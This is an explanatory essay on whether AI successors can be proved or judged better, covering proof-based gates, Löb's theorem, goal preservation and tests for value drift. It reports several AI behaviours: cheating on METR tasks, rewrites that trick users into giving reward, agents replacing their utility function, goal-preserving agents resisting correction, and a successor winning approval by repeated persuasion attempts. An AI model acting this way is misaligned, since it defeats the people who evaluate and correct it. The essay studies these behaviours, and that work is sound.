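Companies that use AI to develop AI have begun to publish their own measures of progress. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Humans supervised Claude's work, and Anthropic noted that its own models had made the ratings.

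This index measures who leads the work, not how good the results are. A company could hand more research to its model without producing better successors. If a newer model rated the later work, part of the increase could come from the change of judge. It would help separate this effect from a real increase if the same model rated both months and researchers checked a random sample.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures performance on tasks instead. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR gave three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated, and it did not consider the figures robust.

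A model's measured time horizon can depend on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person eight hours. It solves 45 honestly, passes 15 by cheating and fails 40. Its success rate is 45% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success and 53% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out. Its time horizon is therefore below eight hours under the first rule and above it under the other two. If a successor cheats more often than its predecessor, counting cheating as success could make it look better even when it solves fewer tasks honestly.

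## Can a successor be proved better before it is used?

A proof that a successor is better could cover every situation that the proof's assumptions describe, whereas a test covers only the tasks in it. Developers could also have the proof before running the successor, which a test requires them to run. Researchers have worked out how an automatic check could use proofs to decide whether to accept a successor, and why no automatic check can recognise every improvement.

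### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how mathematical formulas can refer to themselves. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite poor, and a proof searcher, which runs alongside the solver and generates possible rewrites and proofs about them.

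"Useful" means that the rewrite raises utility, which is usually the total reward the machine can expect from the present time $t$ to the end of its life at time $T$:

$$u=\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\Big].$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and $\mu$ is the probability distribution that describes how the environment responds. The machine carries out a rewrite once it has proved that

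$$u(\text{switch now})>u(\text{keep the present program and go on searching}).$$

The right-hand side includes the utility of any rewrites the machine might find later. Suppose the present program would achieve a utility of 100 if it never changed, and a permanent rewrite would achieve 105. If further search would soon find a rewrite that achieves 120, then waiting has a utility of nearly 120 and the inequality is false. Schmidhuber therefore calls any rewrite that passes this test globally optimal, meaning that making it is better than waiting for an alternative. The machine doesn't need to calculate either utility exactly. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine gains more utility than is lost during the moment it takes to install the change.

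The proof searcher can rewrite itself too, or even delete itself if the best strategy is to repeat one simple action as fast as possible. But the machine has to find its first proof with the searcher it was given. That searcher tries many small proof-generating programs and gives more time to shorter ones. It is slower than the best of these programs by at most a constant factor, but that factor is around $10^{20}$ if the programming language has 10 instructions and the best program is 20 instructions long.

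### What the proof depends on

A proof starts from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. The Gödel machine's axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, the costs and rewards of its actions, the environment and the utility function, and they include the usual rules of arithmetic and probability. The optimality result assumes these axioms are consistent, because anything can be proved from contradictory axioms, including that every rewrite is an improvement.

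Consistent axioms can still be wrong about the world. Suppose they give a robot's battery life as ten hours when it is really six. The machine could prove that a program with nine-hour trips earns more reward, install it and leave the robot stranded. The designer can assume less, for example only that the environment follows some unknown distribution from a broad set. Weaker axioms are less likely to be false, but they support fewer proofs. And since utility is an average, even a rewrite correctly proved better can turn out badly.

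The utility function can also be a poor proxy. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an axiom adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. If those bits come from a button that satisfied users press, a rewrite that tricks people into pressing the button could pass the test. The machine may also replace its utility function, but only if the new one is better according to the old one.

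Gödel proved that if a consistent set of axioms covers arithmetic and a program can list the axioms, some true statements cannot be proved from them. The machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove. This did not worry Schmidhuber, who thought humans could not do much without a proof either. But developers regularly adopt improvements they have only tested, and the Darwin Gödel Machine made large gains with tests instead of proofs.

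### The Löbian obstacle

A harder problem arises when the successor will also make decisions by proving things. In a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered a system that takes an action only after proving from its axioms, called $T$, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor with the same axioms and the same rule. Approving the successor seems to require only a short argument:

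1. The successor will take an action only if $T$ proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever $T$ proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

The parent cannot prove step 2 from $T$, although it relies on $T$ for all its own decisions. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement $S$, if $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $S$, then $S$", then $T$ already proves $S$. The parent can therefore prove "if $T$ proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" only for actions that it could prove safe directly.

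Löb's proof uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself:

$$L:\quad\text{if } T \text{ proves } L\text{, then } S.$$

Assume that $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $S$, then $S$". The argument then runs as follows:

1. If there is a proof of $L$, a program can check it, so $T$ also proves that $T$ proves $L$. Combining this with $L$ itself gives a proof of $S$. So if $T$ proves $L$, then $T$ proves $S$. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out within $T$.
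2. By assumption, $T$ proves that if $T$ proves $S$, then $S$. Joining this to the previous step gives a proof that if $T$ proves $L$, then $S$. But that sentence is $L$, so $T$ has now proved $L$.
3. Since $T$ proves $L$, it also proves $S$, by the first step.

Now let $S$ be "0 = 1". If $T$ could prove that all its theorems are true, it could prove "if $T$ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it would then prove 0 = 1. So only an inconsistent system can prove that all its theorems are true.

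To avoid the obstacle by proving that each of the successor's actions is safe, the parent would have to predict them all. But anyone who could predict all of AlphaZero's moves could play chess as well as AlphaZero, and a successor is worth building mainly because it will find actions that its parent would not. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a related limit. An agent is part of the world it reasons about, so its model of that world has to fit inside the agent. A parent with one gigabyte of memory cannot hold every detail of a successor with ten. It has to reason about what kind of decisions the successor will make without knowing the decisions themselves. Researchers call this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of predicting minds greater than one's own.

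The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine. If a rewrite includes a new proof searcher, the rewrite's utility depends on changes that searcher will make later. Schmidhuber answers that the machine makes the first rewrite only after proving it useful with all those later changes taken into account. That protects the machine from bad rewrites, but by Löb's theorem it may be unable to find such a proof for many good ones.

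### Ways round the obstacle

The parent can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms. Suppose $T_1$ adds to $T_0$ an axiom that everything $T_0$ proves is true, and each later theory extends the one before it in the same way. A parent that uses one of these theories can approve a successor that uses the theory before it. But each successor can prove less than its parent, and a line of successors that starts at $T_{10}$ runs out of levels after ten generations. The mathematician Benja Fallenstein found a sequence of theories that continues downwards forever, so the line need not run out, but the theories still get weaker.

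The parent could also keep running and check each proof the successor finds. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the parent can repeat the steps of a particular proof without assuming that all proofs are trustworthy. But the successor then can't act until the parent has checked its work, and it can't replace the parent.

The system could also rely on probabilities instead of certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties from one version to the next, a behaviour called tiling. The paper sketches some basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. It studies several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked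 best before it received its current information.

Small risks can add up over many generations. If each of 1,000 rewrites has an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance that all are harmless is only about 37%. Some researchers use this kind of argument to defend the search for formal proofs. Critics reply that programmers routinely prove useful facts about particular programs, even though no method works for every program, so the logical obstacle may rarely matter in practice.

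### A program that defeats any gate

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on all automatic gates, whether they use proofs, tests or a judge model. They treat the present system $p$ and a proposed successor $q$ as programs. In their simplest example, a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A gate $V(p,q)$ must always stop and either accept or reject $q$. An ideal gate would be sound (it accepts only improvements) and complete (it accepts every improvement).

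No such gate exists. Let $p$ be a program that outputs 0, and let $q$ do the following:

1. Run the gate on $p$ and $q$.
2. If the gate accepts $q$, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects $q$, output 1.

| Gate's decision | Output and score of $q$ | Gate's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | It accepted a program no better than $p$ |
| Reject | 1 | It rejected an improvement |

Programs can reproduce their own code, so $q$ can give the gate a copy of itself. The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general theorem about this, and programmers set themselves the puzzle of writing short programs that print their own source. The argument doesn't depend on how good the gate is. A larger test suite or a more capable judge fails in the same way, because $q$ can run that one instead. The argument also applies to any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as one possible score is higher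 than another.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which rules out any general procedure for deciding non-trivial facts about what programs do. Their proof adds an explicit program that defeats the gate, and they extend it to a task that seems easier, in which the gate receives a list of proposals and only has to find one improvement if the list contains any. The gate fails on a list that starts with a program like $q$, which outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise, followed by copies of $p$. If the gate picks $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If it picks a copy of $p$, that isn't an improvement either. If it picks nothing, $q$ outputs 1 and the gate has missed an improvement. The gate fails even if it can read the code that produces the list.

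### Randomness and secrecy

Moser and colleagues show that even a gate that flips coins cannot be right at least two thirds of the time on every pair of programs, although $q$ cannot compute in advance what such a gate will decide. A gate that flips ten coins, for example, has 1,024 possible runs. A deterministic gate can go through all of them and follow the majority. If the random gate were right at least two thirds of the time on every pair, the deterministic gate would always be right, which the theorem already rules out.

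Keeping the gate's code secret does not make the gate right about every program, because $q$ still exists even if the proposer may be unable to write it. Secrecy can still help in practice. In the Atari experiments, the sealed audit often worked better when the agents could not see its scores. But a proposer that learns which updates a gate accepted can gradually learn to predict its decisions. A gate that remembers earlier proposals also cannot be right about every program, because for every state of its memory there is some program that it judges wrongly.

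### Gates that err on only one side

The theorem describes the worst case. Hardly any successor will contain a copy of its own gate and do the opposite of what the gate decides, and a gate may be right about every update that a particular system proposes. The theorem rules out only a guarantee of both soundness and completeness for all possible programs, so it does not prevent systems from improving.

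A gate can easily guarantee soundness alone, by rejecting every change, or completeness alone, by accepting every change. A Gödel machine is much more useful than either of these gates, because it accepts only changes that come with a valid proof. If its axioms are true, it never accepts a change that is harmful according to its own utility function, but it misses infinitely many improvements.

To see why, take a $q$ known to output 1. It improves on $p$ exactly when $p$ never outputs 1, which includes the case where $p$ runs forever. A program could work through all possible proofs and list every pair the gate would accept. If the gate missed only a finite number of improvements, someone could add those pairs by hand to complete the list, then confirm that any given program never outputs 1 by waiting for its pair with $q$ to appear. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no such method exists.

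The theorem covers only procedures that a computer can carry out completely, so it does not apply to a gate that depends on a person's decision. Moser and colleagues regard this as a reason to use information from outside the automatic loop. But consulting a person does not make the gate reliable, since people can overlook a flaw in a million lines of code or prefer a worse answer because it is longer.

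### What a time limit recovers

Real tests have time limits, and Moser and colleagues show that an automatic gate can be perfect if it has to judge only what programs do within a fixed time. A program's timed score is 1 if it outputs 1 within $T$ steps and 0 otherwise. The gate considers a fixed number of proposals, limits the time for generating each one and runs each for at most $T$ steps. It then accepts the first whose timed score is higher than the present system's. By this measure, it never accepts a proposal that isn't an improvement, and it always finds an improvement if the proposals generated in time include one.

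The contrary program no longer works. Suppose the limit is 1,000 steps and the gate tests ten candidates. Running the gate takes more than 1,000 steps, so a candidate that tries to run it exceeds the limit and scores 0.

The limits can differ between updates, but the gate must be able to calculate them before it starts. The result also extends to agents that interact with an environment, if the numbers of steps and possible observations are finite and the gate can calculate all the probabilities and rewards exactly. In practice, this calculation can take far too long. With 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps, there are up to $10^{20}$ histories to check.

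### Six tasks and a falling true score

A perfect gate for the timed score can still approve a series of harmful changes. Moser and colleagues construct an example for any even number of tasks. With six tasks, the first version solves all of them, but too slowly for the time limit. Each update makes the system fast on one task and stops it from solving another:

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Timed score | True score |
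|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts every update because the timed score rises from 0 to 3, but the number of tasks the system can eventually solve falls from 6 to 3. The example needs no adversary, and none of the programs examines the gate or refers to itself. Each has its fast, slow and wrong answers written into its code.

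Whether this is decline depends on the intended standard. If an answer is useless after the time limit, the timed score is the right measure and every update is an improvement. But every update makes the system worse if users would gladly wait. A developer can detect this loss by sometimes testing versions with a longer limit, as Moser and colleagues recommend. They do not settle how much harm could accumulate if the system adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

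### Better search or wider ability

A proof can sometimes show that a successor can do something its predecessor could not. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, distinguishes this from finding solutions faster when the system could already reach them. Either kind of gain can raise a benchmark score.

In his largest experiment, each program takes eight inputs, each 0 or 1, and combines them in pairs through a tree of seven nodes until one output remains. Each node applies the logical operation AND, OR or XOR. An automatic repair agent starts with AND at every node and must change nodes until the program gives the right output for all 256 possible inputs. The agent can build $3^4=81$ different programs if it may change only the four nodes at the bottom of the tree, and $3^7=2{,}187$ if it may change all seven.

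With full permission, an agent that tried programs blindly needed an average of 1,094 checks to find the right one. An agent that remembered each input on which a program had failed, and skipped later programs that would fail on it too, needed an average of 10.42 checks and never more than 35. On a benchmark with a limit of 35 checks, it would solve every task, while the blind agent would solve 1.6% of them. Yet both agents could find the same 2,187 programs if they had enough checks. The agent that remembered failures still had to examine many programs internally, so its computation did not fall in proportion to its checks.

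Letting the agent change more nodes provably widens the range of tasks it can solve. Suppose the output should be 1 whenever the first four inputs are all 1 or the last four are all 1. If the input is four 1s followed by four 0s, the correct output is 1. The right half of the tree receives only 0s, so it outputs 0, because AND, OR and XOR all return 0 when their inputs are 0. Under the old permission, the top node must remain AND, so the final output is 0 and no search method could find a correct program. Under the new permission, the agent can solve the task by changing the top node to OR.

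The wider permission also makes search harder. A blind agent limited to the bottom nodes finds any of its 81 programs within 81 checks. With full permission and the same number of checks, it would find only about 4% of them on average. So a successor that can provably do more may still do worse on the tasks its predecessor could already solve.

Lu's experiment used explicit search rules and complete specifications, with no neural network. It shows how to separate the two kinds of gain in a small, closed system, but it does not measure how often either occurs in language-model agents.

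### Limiting the risk of a wrong choice

When nobody can prove that a successor is better, a developer can still limit the chance of choosing a worse one. Lu gives a rule for comparing two versions on $m$ fresh tasks, with the difference between their scores on each task ranging from −1 to 1. The developer accepts the successor only if the average difference is greater than

$$\tau+b+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

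Here $\tau$ is the gain the developer wants, $b$ allows for differences between the test and actual use, and $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of wrongly accepting the successor. This risk adds up over repeated decisions, so to compare 100 proposals with a total risk of at most 5%, the developer can set $\delta$ to 0.0005 for each. If $\tau$ and $b$ are zero, the successor must then win by an average of more than 0.123 on 1,000 tasks, or 0.039 on 10,000.

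The tasks have to be fresh for each proposal, even if the agent never sees them. Suppose a hidden test consists of one task drawn at random from a list of 20, and each of 20 candidates can solve only one task on the list, different for each. Each candidate has a 5% chance of passing, but if the developer tries them all on the same hidden task, one is certain to pass. The sealed audit reused its games across proposals, so keeping them secret does not by itself justify treating each decision as a fresh test.

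Collecting more test data does not help determine the right value of $b$ either. If every test task shows a gain of 1 while actual use shows a loss of 1, a larger test only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. Setting $b=2$ would cover the difference, but the rule would then reject every successor. The developer needs evidence from outside the test to know how closely the test matches real use.

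A proof also cannot supply a goal that nobody has stated. In another of Lu's examples, a person privately chooses 0 or 1 and wants the system to output that number. If the system has no information about the choice, it cannot guarantee a right answer, so if it must never be wrong, it cannot answer at all. Once the person reveals the number, a program that always outputs it is provably correct.

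## If a successor judges by different standards, is that progress or drift?

A stated goal settles what counts as an improvement only as long as the goal stays the same. Suppose a publisher uses an AI editor to revise popular articles about medicine. The present version favours smooth, friendly prose. Its successor prefers a bare style, with short sentences and a number for every uncertainty, and readers at first dislike it. Each version grades articles in both styles out of 10:

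| | Old style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| Old editor's grades | 8 | 6 |
| New editor's grades | 5 | 9 |

The change of style loses two points by the old standard and gains four by the new one. If the successor had instead learned from click counts to exaggerate every risk, each editor would still prefer its own style. The table could then look the same, so we couldn't tell from it whether the successor had learned or been corrupted.

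If both editors aim at readers' understanding and treat style only as a means to it, the publisher can judge a change of standard by testing what readers understood. The change is harder to judge when the aim itself has changed, for example from readers' enjoyment to their understanding.

### Why a goal-directed system tends to keep its goals

One response is to build systems that never change their aims. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced AI systems would tend to develop certain behaviours unless their designers counteracted them. Protecting their own goals is one of these behaviours, for the following reasons:

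1. A goal-directed system chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve its present goals.
2. Changing those goals would change what all its later versions do.
3. Later versions with different goals would usually do less for the present ones.
4. The system will therefore usually reject the change.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot designed to win as many games of chess as possible. If somebody tried to make it value checkers too, it would resist, because it would then play less chess. If it expects to win 1,000 more games of chess with its present goal and 500 with the new one, it will refuse the change. But if its owner will unplug it for refusing, it will accept, because it would rather win 500 games than none.

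Omohundro (2009) mentions two stranger exceptions in *AGI-08 Talk*. One system deletes parts of its goal to save memory because it expects never to need them. Another adds a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and reveals this desire to deter attackers. He credits the second idea to Carl Shulman.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics and found that it holds only for some designs. In their model, an agent's action can also replace the utility function that will guide its next choice. Each step earns a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ makes later steps count for less. One design, which they call realistic, values an action $a$ at time $t$ by

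$$Q_t(a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\;\Big|\;a\Big],$$

where $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$. The present utility function $u_t$ scores the whole future, and the expectation allows for the fact that the modified agent will choose the later actions.

In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, so the highest possible total is $1/(1-0.9)=10$. Normal play earns 0.5 per step, or 5 in total. An agent that no longer cared about chess would play badly and earn 0.1 per step by the original utility function, or 1 in total.

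| Design | How it values the future | Keep the goal | Replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By the present one, as if its later choices would not change | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By the present one, allowing for changed choices | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal, and the ignorant one has no reason to prefer either option, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts by choosing optimally, every later version it actually turns itself into will also act optimally by the original utility function. A realistic agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations.

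The proof assumes that the agent optimises perfectly and knows what each modification will do. It also doesn't cover an agent that keeps its goal but tampers with the chess program so that it reports false wins. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) relaxed the assumptions of perfect optimisation and perfect knowledge. Inaccurate knowledge did not later misalign the agent's goals, but imperfect optimisation could make alignment decay exponentially. For example, if each modification preserved 95% of an agent's alignment by some measure, about 8% would remain after 50 modifications.

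Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that when an agent abandons a goal, it isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it, and on the second day she leaves the wall unfinished, but by then she no longer wants it blue. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic replied that her mistake comes on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall but gives up something she needs to get one.

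Southan agreed in the discussion that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that AI systems might preserve their goals for other reasons. For developers, the design of the system matters more than the definition of rationality. If a system scores the whole future by its present goal, the theorem applies to it, within the theorem's assumptions, whether or not rationality requires this.

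### Why keeping a goal can block its correction

A system that protects a good goal will protect a bad one too. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that if designers specify the utility function wrongly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to change it. An agent meant to learn its goals gradually would even have reason to modify itself to stop learning.

Suppose the publisher first tells the editor to maximise readers' ratings, then discovers that readers give high ratings to comforting falsehoods. An editor of the realistic type would count a corrected instruction as a loss, because following it would lower future ratings. The Gödel machine has the same limitation, since it adopts a new utility function only if the change scores better under the old one.

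Goal preservation can therefore prevent corruption, but only by also preventing some kinds of learning. A developer who wants to allow that learning needs a way to judge whether a change in standards is an improvement. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several, each based on what somebody would conclude after a better process of thought.

### Reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described how people can revise their moral standards without treating any of them as final. They start with considered judgements, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, which they make confidently, calmly and without a personal stake. They then look for general principles that fit these judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever seems less convincing, and continue until the principles and judgements agree. Rawls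 called the result reflective equilibrium. In the more demanding version, people also consider rival principles and the arguments for them.

The same method can revise a standard for writing. Suppose the editor's rule is that shorter articles are better, but experienced readers are sure that one long account of a patient's illness is excellent. The editor could replace the rule with one that every passage should help the reader understand something. The new rule might count against an anecdote that everybody had liked, and the readers would have to decide whether to keep the rule or their opinion of the anecdote.

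On this account, an article is better than any human example if it ranks higher by the principles and judgements that survive this process. It need not resemble any of those examples, because principles drawn from existing articles can also apply to a new one. Readers who dislike it at first could conclude from their own principles that they have good reason to prefer it.

The main objection to reflective equilibrium is that beliefs can be consistent and still wrong. The philosopher Richard Brandt argued that making initial judgements fit together does not make them credible if they were not credible to begin with. People who firmly believe that medical articles should never worry anyone could settle on consistent principles that allow articles to leave out serious risks. Considering rival arguments might change their minds, but different groups could still reach different equilibria. Rawls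 did not claim to know whether everyone would reach the same one.

### Extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) begins with a simpler case. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A grants his request without giving him what he wants. A person's volition, in this sense, is what they would choose with better information.

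Yudkowsky extended the idea to humanity as a whole. He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had matured further together. It should act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. He also described three things that make a volition harder to use:

- Spread is unpredictability, as when a person might grow to want either of two things.
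- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would complain whether or not he got a banana.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

An article would be better than any human example if readers would prefer it after this kind of growth, whatever their first reaction to its bare style. The distance is short if they would like the article as soon as someone explained its purpose, and long if their future selves would like it for reasons that present readers could not understand.

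Yudkowsky thought that distant wishes should count for less, especially when they are used to justify doing something rather than preventing it. He imagined an 80% chance that people's remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can understand now. That chance probably justifies stopping people from destroying cheesecake, though it may not justify filling the world with it. By the same reasoning, the publisher might keep articles in the new style available without making every reader use them.

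The proposal also addresses the worry about correction. If people, on reflection, would not want a system that acts on their extrapolated wishes, the system should replace itself or shut down. Yudkowsky wanted an AI whose goals people could correct, even after it modified itself.

Nobody knows how to carry out the extrapolation, and the result depends on which changes count as growth. A reader might love the bare style after ten years of reading scientific papers, or hate it after ten years of reading novels, and would know more than they do today in either case. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* argues that we have no theory of what is capable of becoming wise, and that Yudkowsky's proposal does not supply the central part of one. Yudkowsky wrote that the remaining problems might be impossible or badly defined.

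### Amplification

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) defines a person's considered judgement more precisely. In this thought experiment, Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the same machine. He can therefore consult copies of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. The process is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

To judge an article, Hugh could ask one copy to check its statistics, another to compare it with the best existing articles and a third to look for readers it might mislead. If each copy consults ten others and the chain stops after six levels of copies, the process uses

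$$1+10+10^2+\cdots+10^6=1{,}111{,}111$$

If each of the Hughs spends an hour, Hugh's answer rests on more than a million hours of work. An article would be better than any human example if Hugh, with this help, judged it to be better.

Amplification is the practical counterpart of this idea. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* outlines a procedure in which a person works with many copies of a simple AI agent, and developers then train a faster agent to do what the whole group does. The person works with copies of the new agent in the next round. If $H$ is the person and $A_n$ the agent after $n$ rounds, then

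$$A_{n+1}=\text{Distil}\big(\text{Amplify}(H,A_n)\big).$$

The standard thus develops with the agent, and a person takes part in every round.

A million copies of Hugh share his blind spots, so more of his time doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. If he has no ear for rhythm, neither does any copy, and dividing an article into small questions may make its rhythm even harder to judge.

Another problem with the unlimited version is logical. More than one set of answers may satisfy the definition, as a commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out. For example, if Hugh always repeats what his copy tells him, "the old style is better" and "the new style is better" are both consistent answers. A chain with a last level avoids this because the Hughs at the end have to answer without help.

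Christiano was unsure whether practical versions would be as capable as the AI behind them, or would keep reflecting the person's judgement. A more guarded person would make the system less capable but more likely to serve that person's interests. This matters most in the version where an AI learns to give the answer the person rates highest, since it could learn to give persuasive answers instead of good ones.

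### Judging how the change came about

The publisher can examine how the successor's standard changed, even though it cannot consult ideal readers or a million Hughs. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of essays, takes this approach to changes in human values. One person suspects there is something valuable in jazz and spends weeks listening until he loves it. Another comes to love jazz because a cult uses drugs and psychological pressure on her. Both end up loving jazz, but only the first person chose the process and could have stopped it. According to the series, AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes like the second nor prevent legitimate ones.

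Four practical tests apply similar ideas to the AI editor. Each can provide evidence that the editor's new taste is progress, but each can also give the wrong answer.

#### Does the old editor endorse the change once it has seen the reasons?

The successor might show its predecessor that many readers of the friendly articles misremember how likely a side effect is. If the predecessor's standards already include reader understanding, it can accept the new style by those standards. Its acceptance would be stronger evidence of progress than the successor's approval of itself.

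But the successor could win the old editor's endorsement by persuasion. If it can try 200 versions of its case on a copy of the old editor, and each has an independent 2% chance of approval whatever the merits of the new style, at least one will succeed about 98% of the time. A publisher who sees only the successful version will think good reasons convinced the old editor. A long list of claims might also work, as it did on people in the persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues. The publisher can limit the successor to one attempt, have another model argue against its case, and check the claims independently.

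The test can also reject progress. If the reasons for a good change depend on a concept the old editor cannot represent, the editor may refuse the change no matter how honestly the successor explains it, just as Fred could not evaluate a plan that depended on years of study he had not done.

#### Do different routes of reflection reach the same conclusion?

The publisher could ask one panel to start with principles of good medical writing and another to start by comparing articles. A third could consist of AI judges from a different company. Agreement among the three panels would be good evidence if their mistakes were independent.

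But if all three panels learned from the same writing guides, they may share the mistaken belief that short sentences are always clearer, and their agreement would add almost nothing. For the test to be useful, the publisher has to choose panels that differ in training and experience as well as method.

Disagreement doesn't prove drift either. Doctors might prefer the bare style because they want the numbers quickly, while anxious patients might prefer the friendly one. Hume accepted that good critics can differ in this way. The successor may have found a style that is better for one group, and we would reject that improvement if we required general agreement.

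#### Does the change predict something that people can check?

The successor might predict that readers who dislike the bare style today will prefer it after two months, or that they will remember risks more accurately. The publisher can then randomly assign readers to the two styles and see whether the prediction comes true. This test can reveal an error even if the old editor, the panels and the successor all share it.

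A correct prediction can mislead if the publisher counts only the remaining subscribers. Suppose 1,000 subscribers receive the new style, and at first 400 like it and 600 dislike it. Over two months, 500 of those who dislike it cancel, and nobody changes their mind. Approval rises from 40% to 80% because 400 of the 500 remaining subscribers like the style. The publisher must therefore also follow up with those who left.

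Even if every reader stays, people often come to like something simply because they see it repeatedly, so the exaggerated style might pass the same test after two months. Better memory for risks would be stronger evidence, but only of improvement in that respect. If readers remember every number but no longer enjoy the articles, the successful prediction does not show whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

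#### Can people reverse the change?

The publisher can limit the damage from a mistake by keeping a copy of the old editor, offering both styles and returning to the old one if the experiment goes badly. Yudkowsky similarly wanted the first version of his proposed system to avoid steps that later versions could not undo.

Restoring the old program may not undo the new one's effect on people's taste. If the bare style dominates for five years, writers may learn to imitate it and readers may find anything else childish. The publisher could switch back in a minute, but almost nobody would want it to. The test was supposed to settle whether this change is progress or drift, but by then the people deciding would have acquired the new taste.

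A change can also be valuable because people can't easily reverse it. Someone who learns to recognise a misleading statistic may never again enjoy an article built around one. We would not usually call this corruption just because the person can't unlearn the skill. And a harmful style does harm while it is in use, even if the publisher can remove it later.

#### When one influence defeats all four tests

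If most web articles already use the bare style, an old editor retrained on recent text may endorse it, panels may agree that it is better, and readers may come to like it as predicted. Returning to the old style would still be possible but unpopular. All four results would come from the spread of the style, so they would not be independent pieces of evidence.

To reduce this risk, the publisher can keep the old editor unchanged and recruit readers who have seen little of the new style. It can record their opinions before they hear the case for the change, and again after they have heard both sides and used each style for several months. If these readers understand the new style no better and still prefer the friendly articles, the successor's higher grades for its own work are not a good reason to call the change progress.
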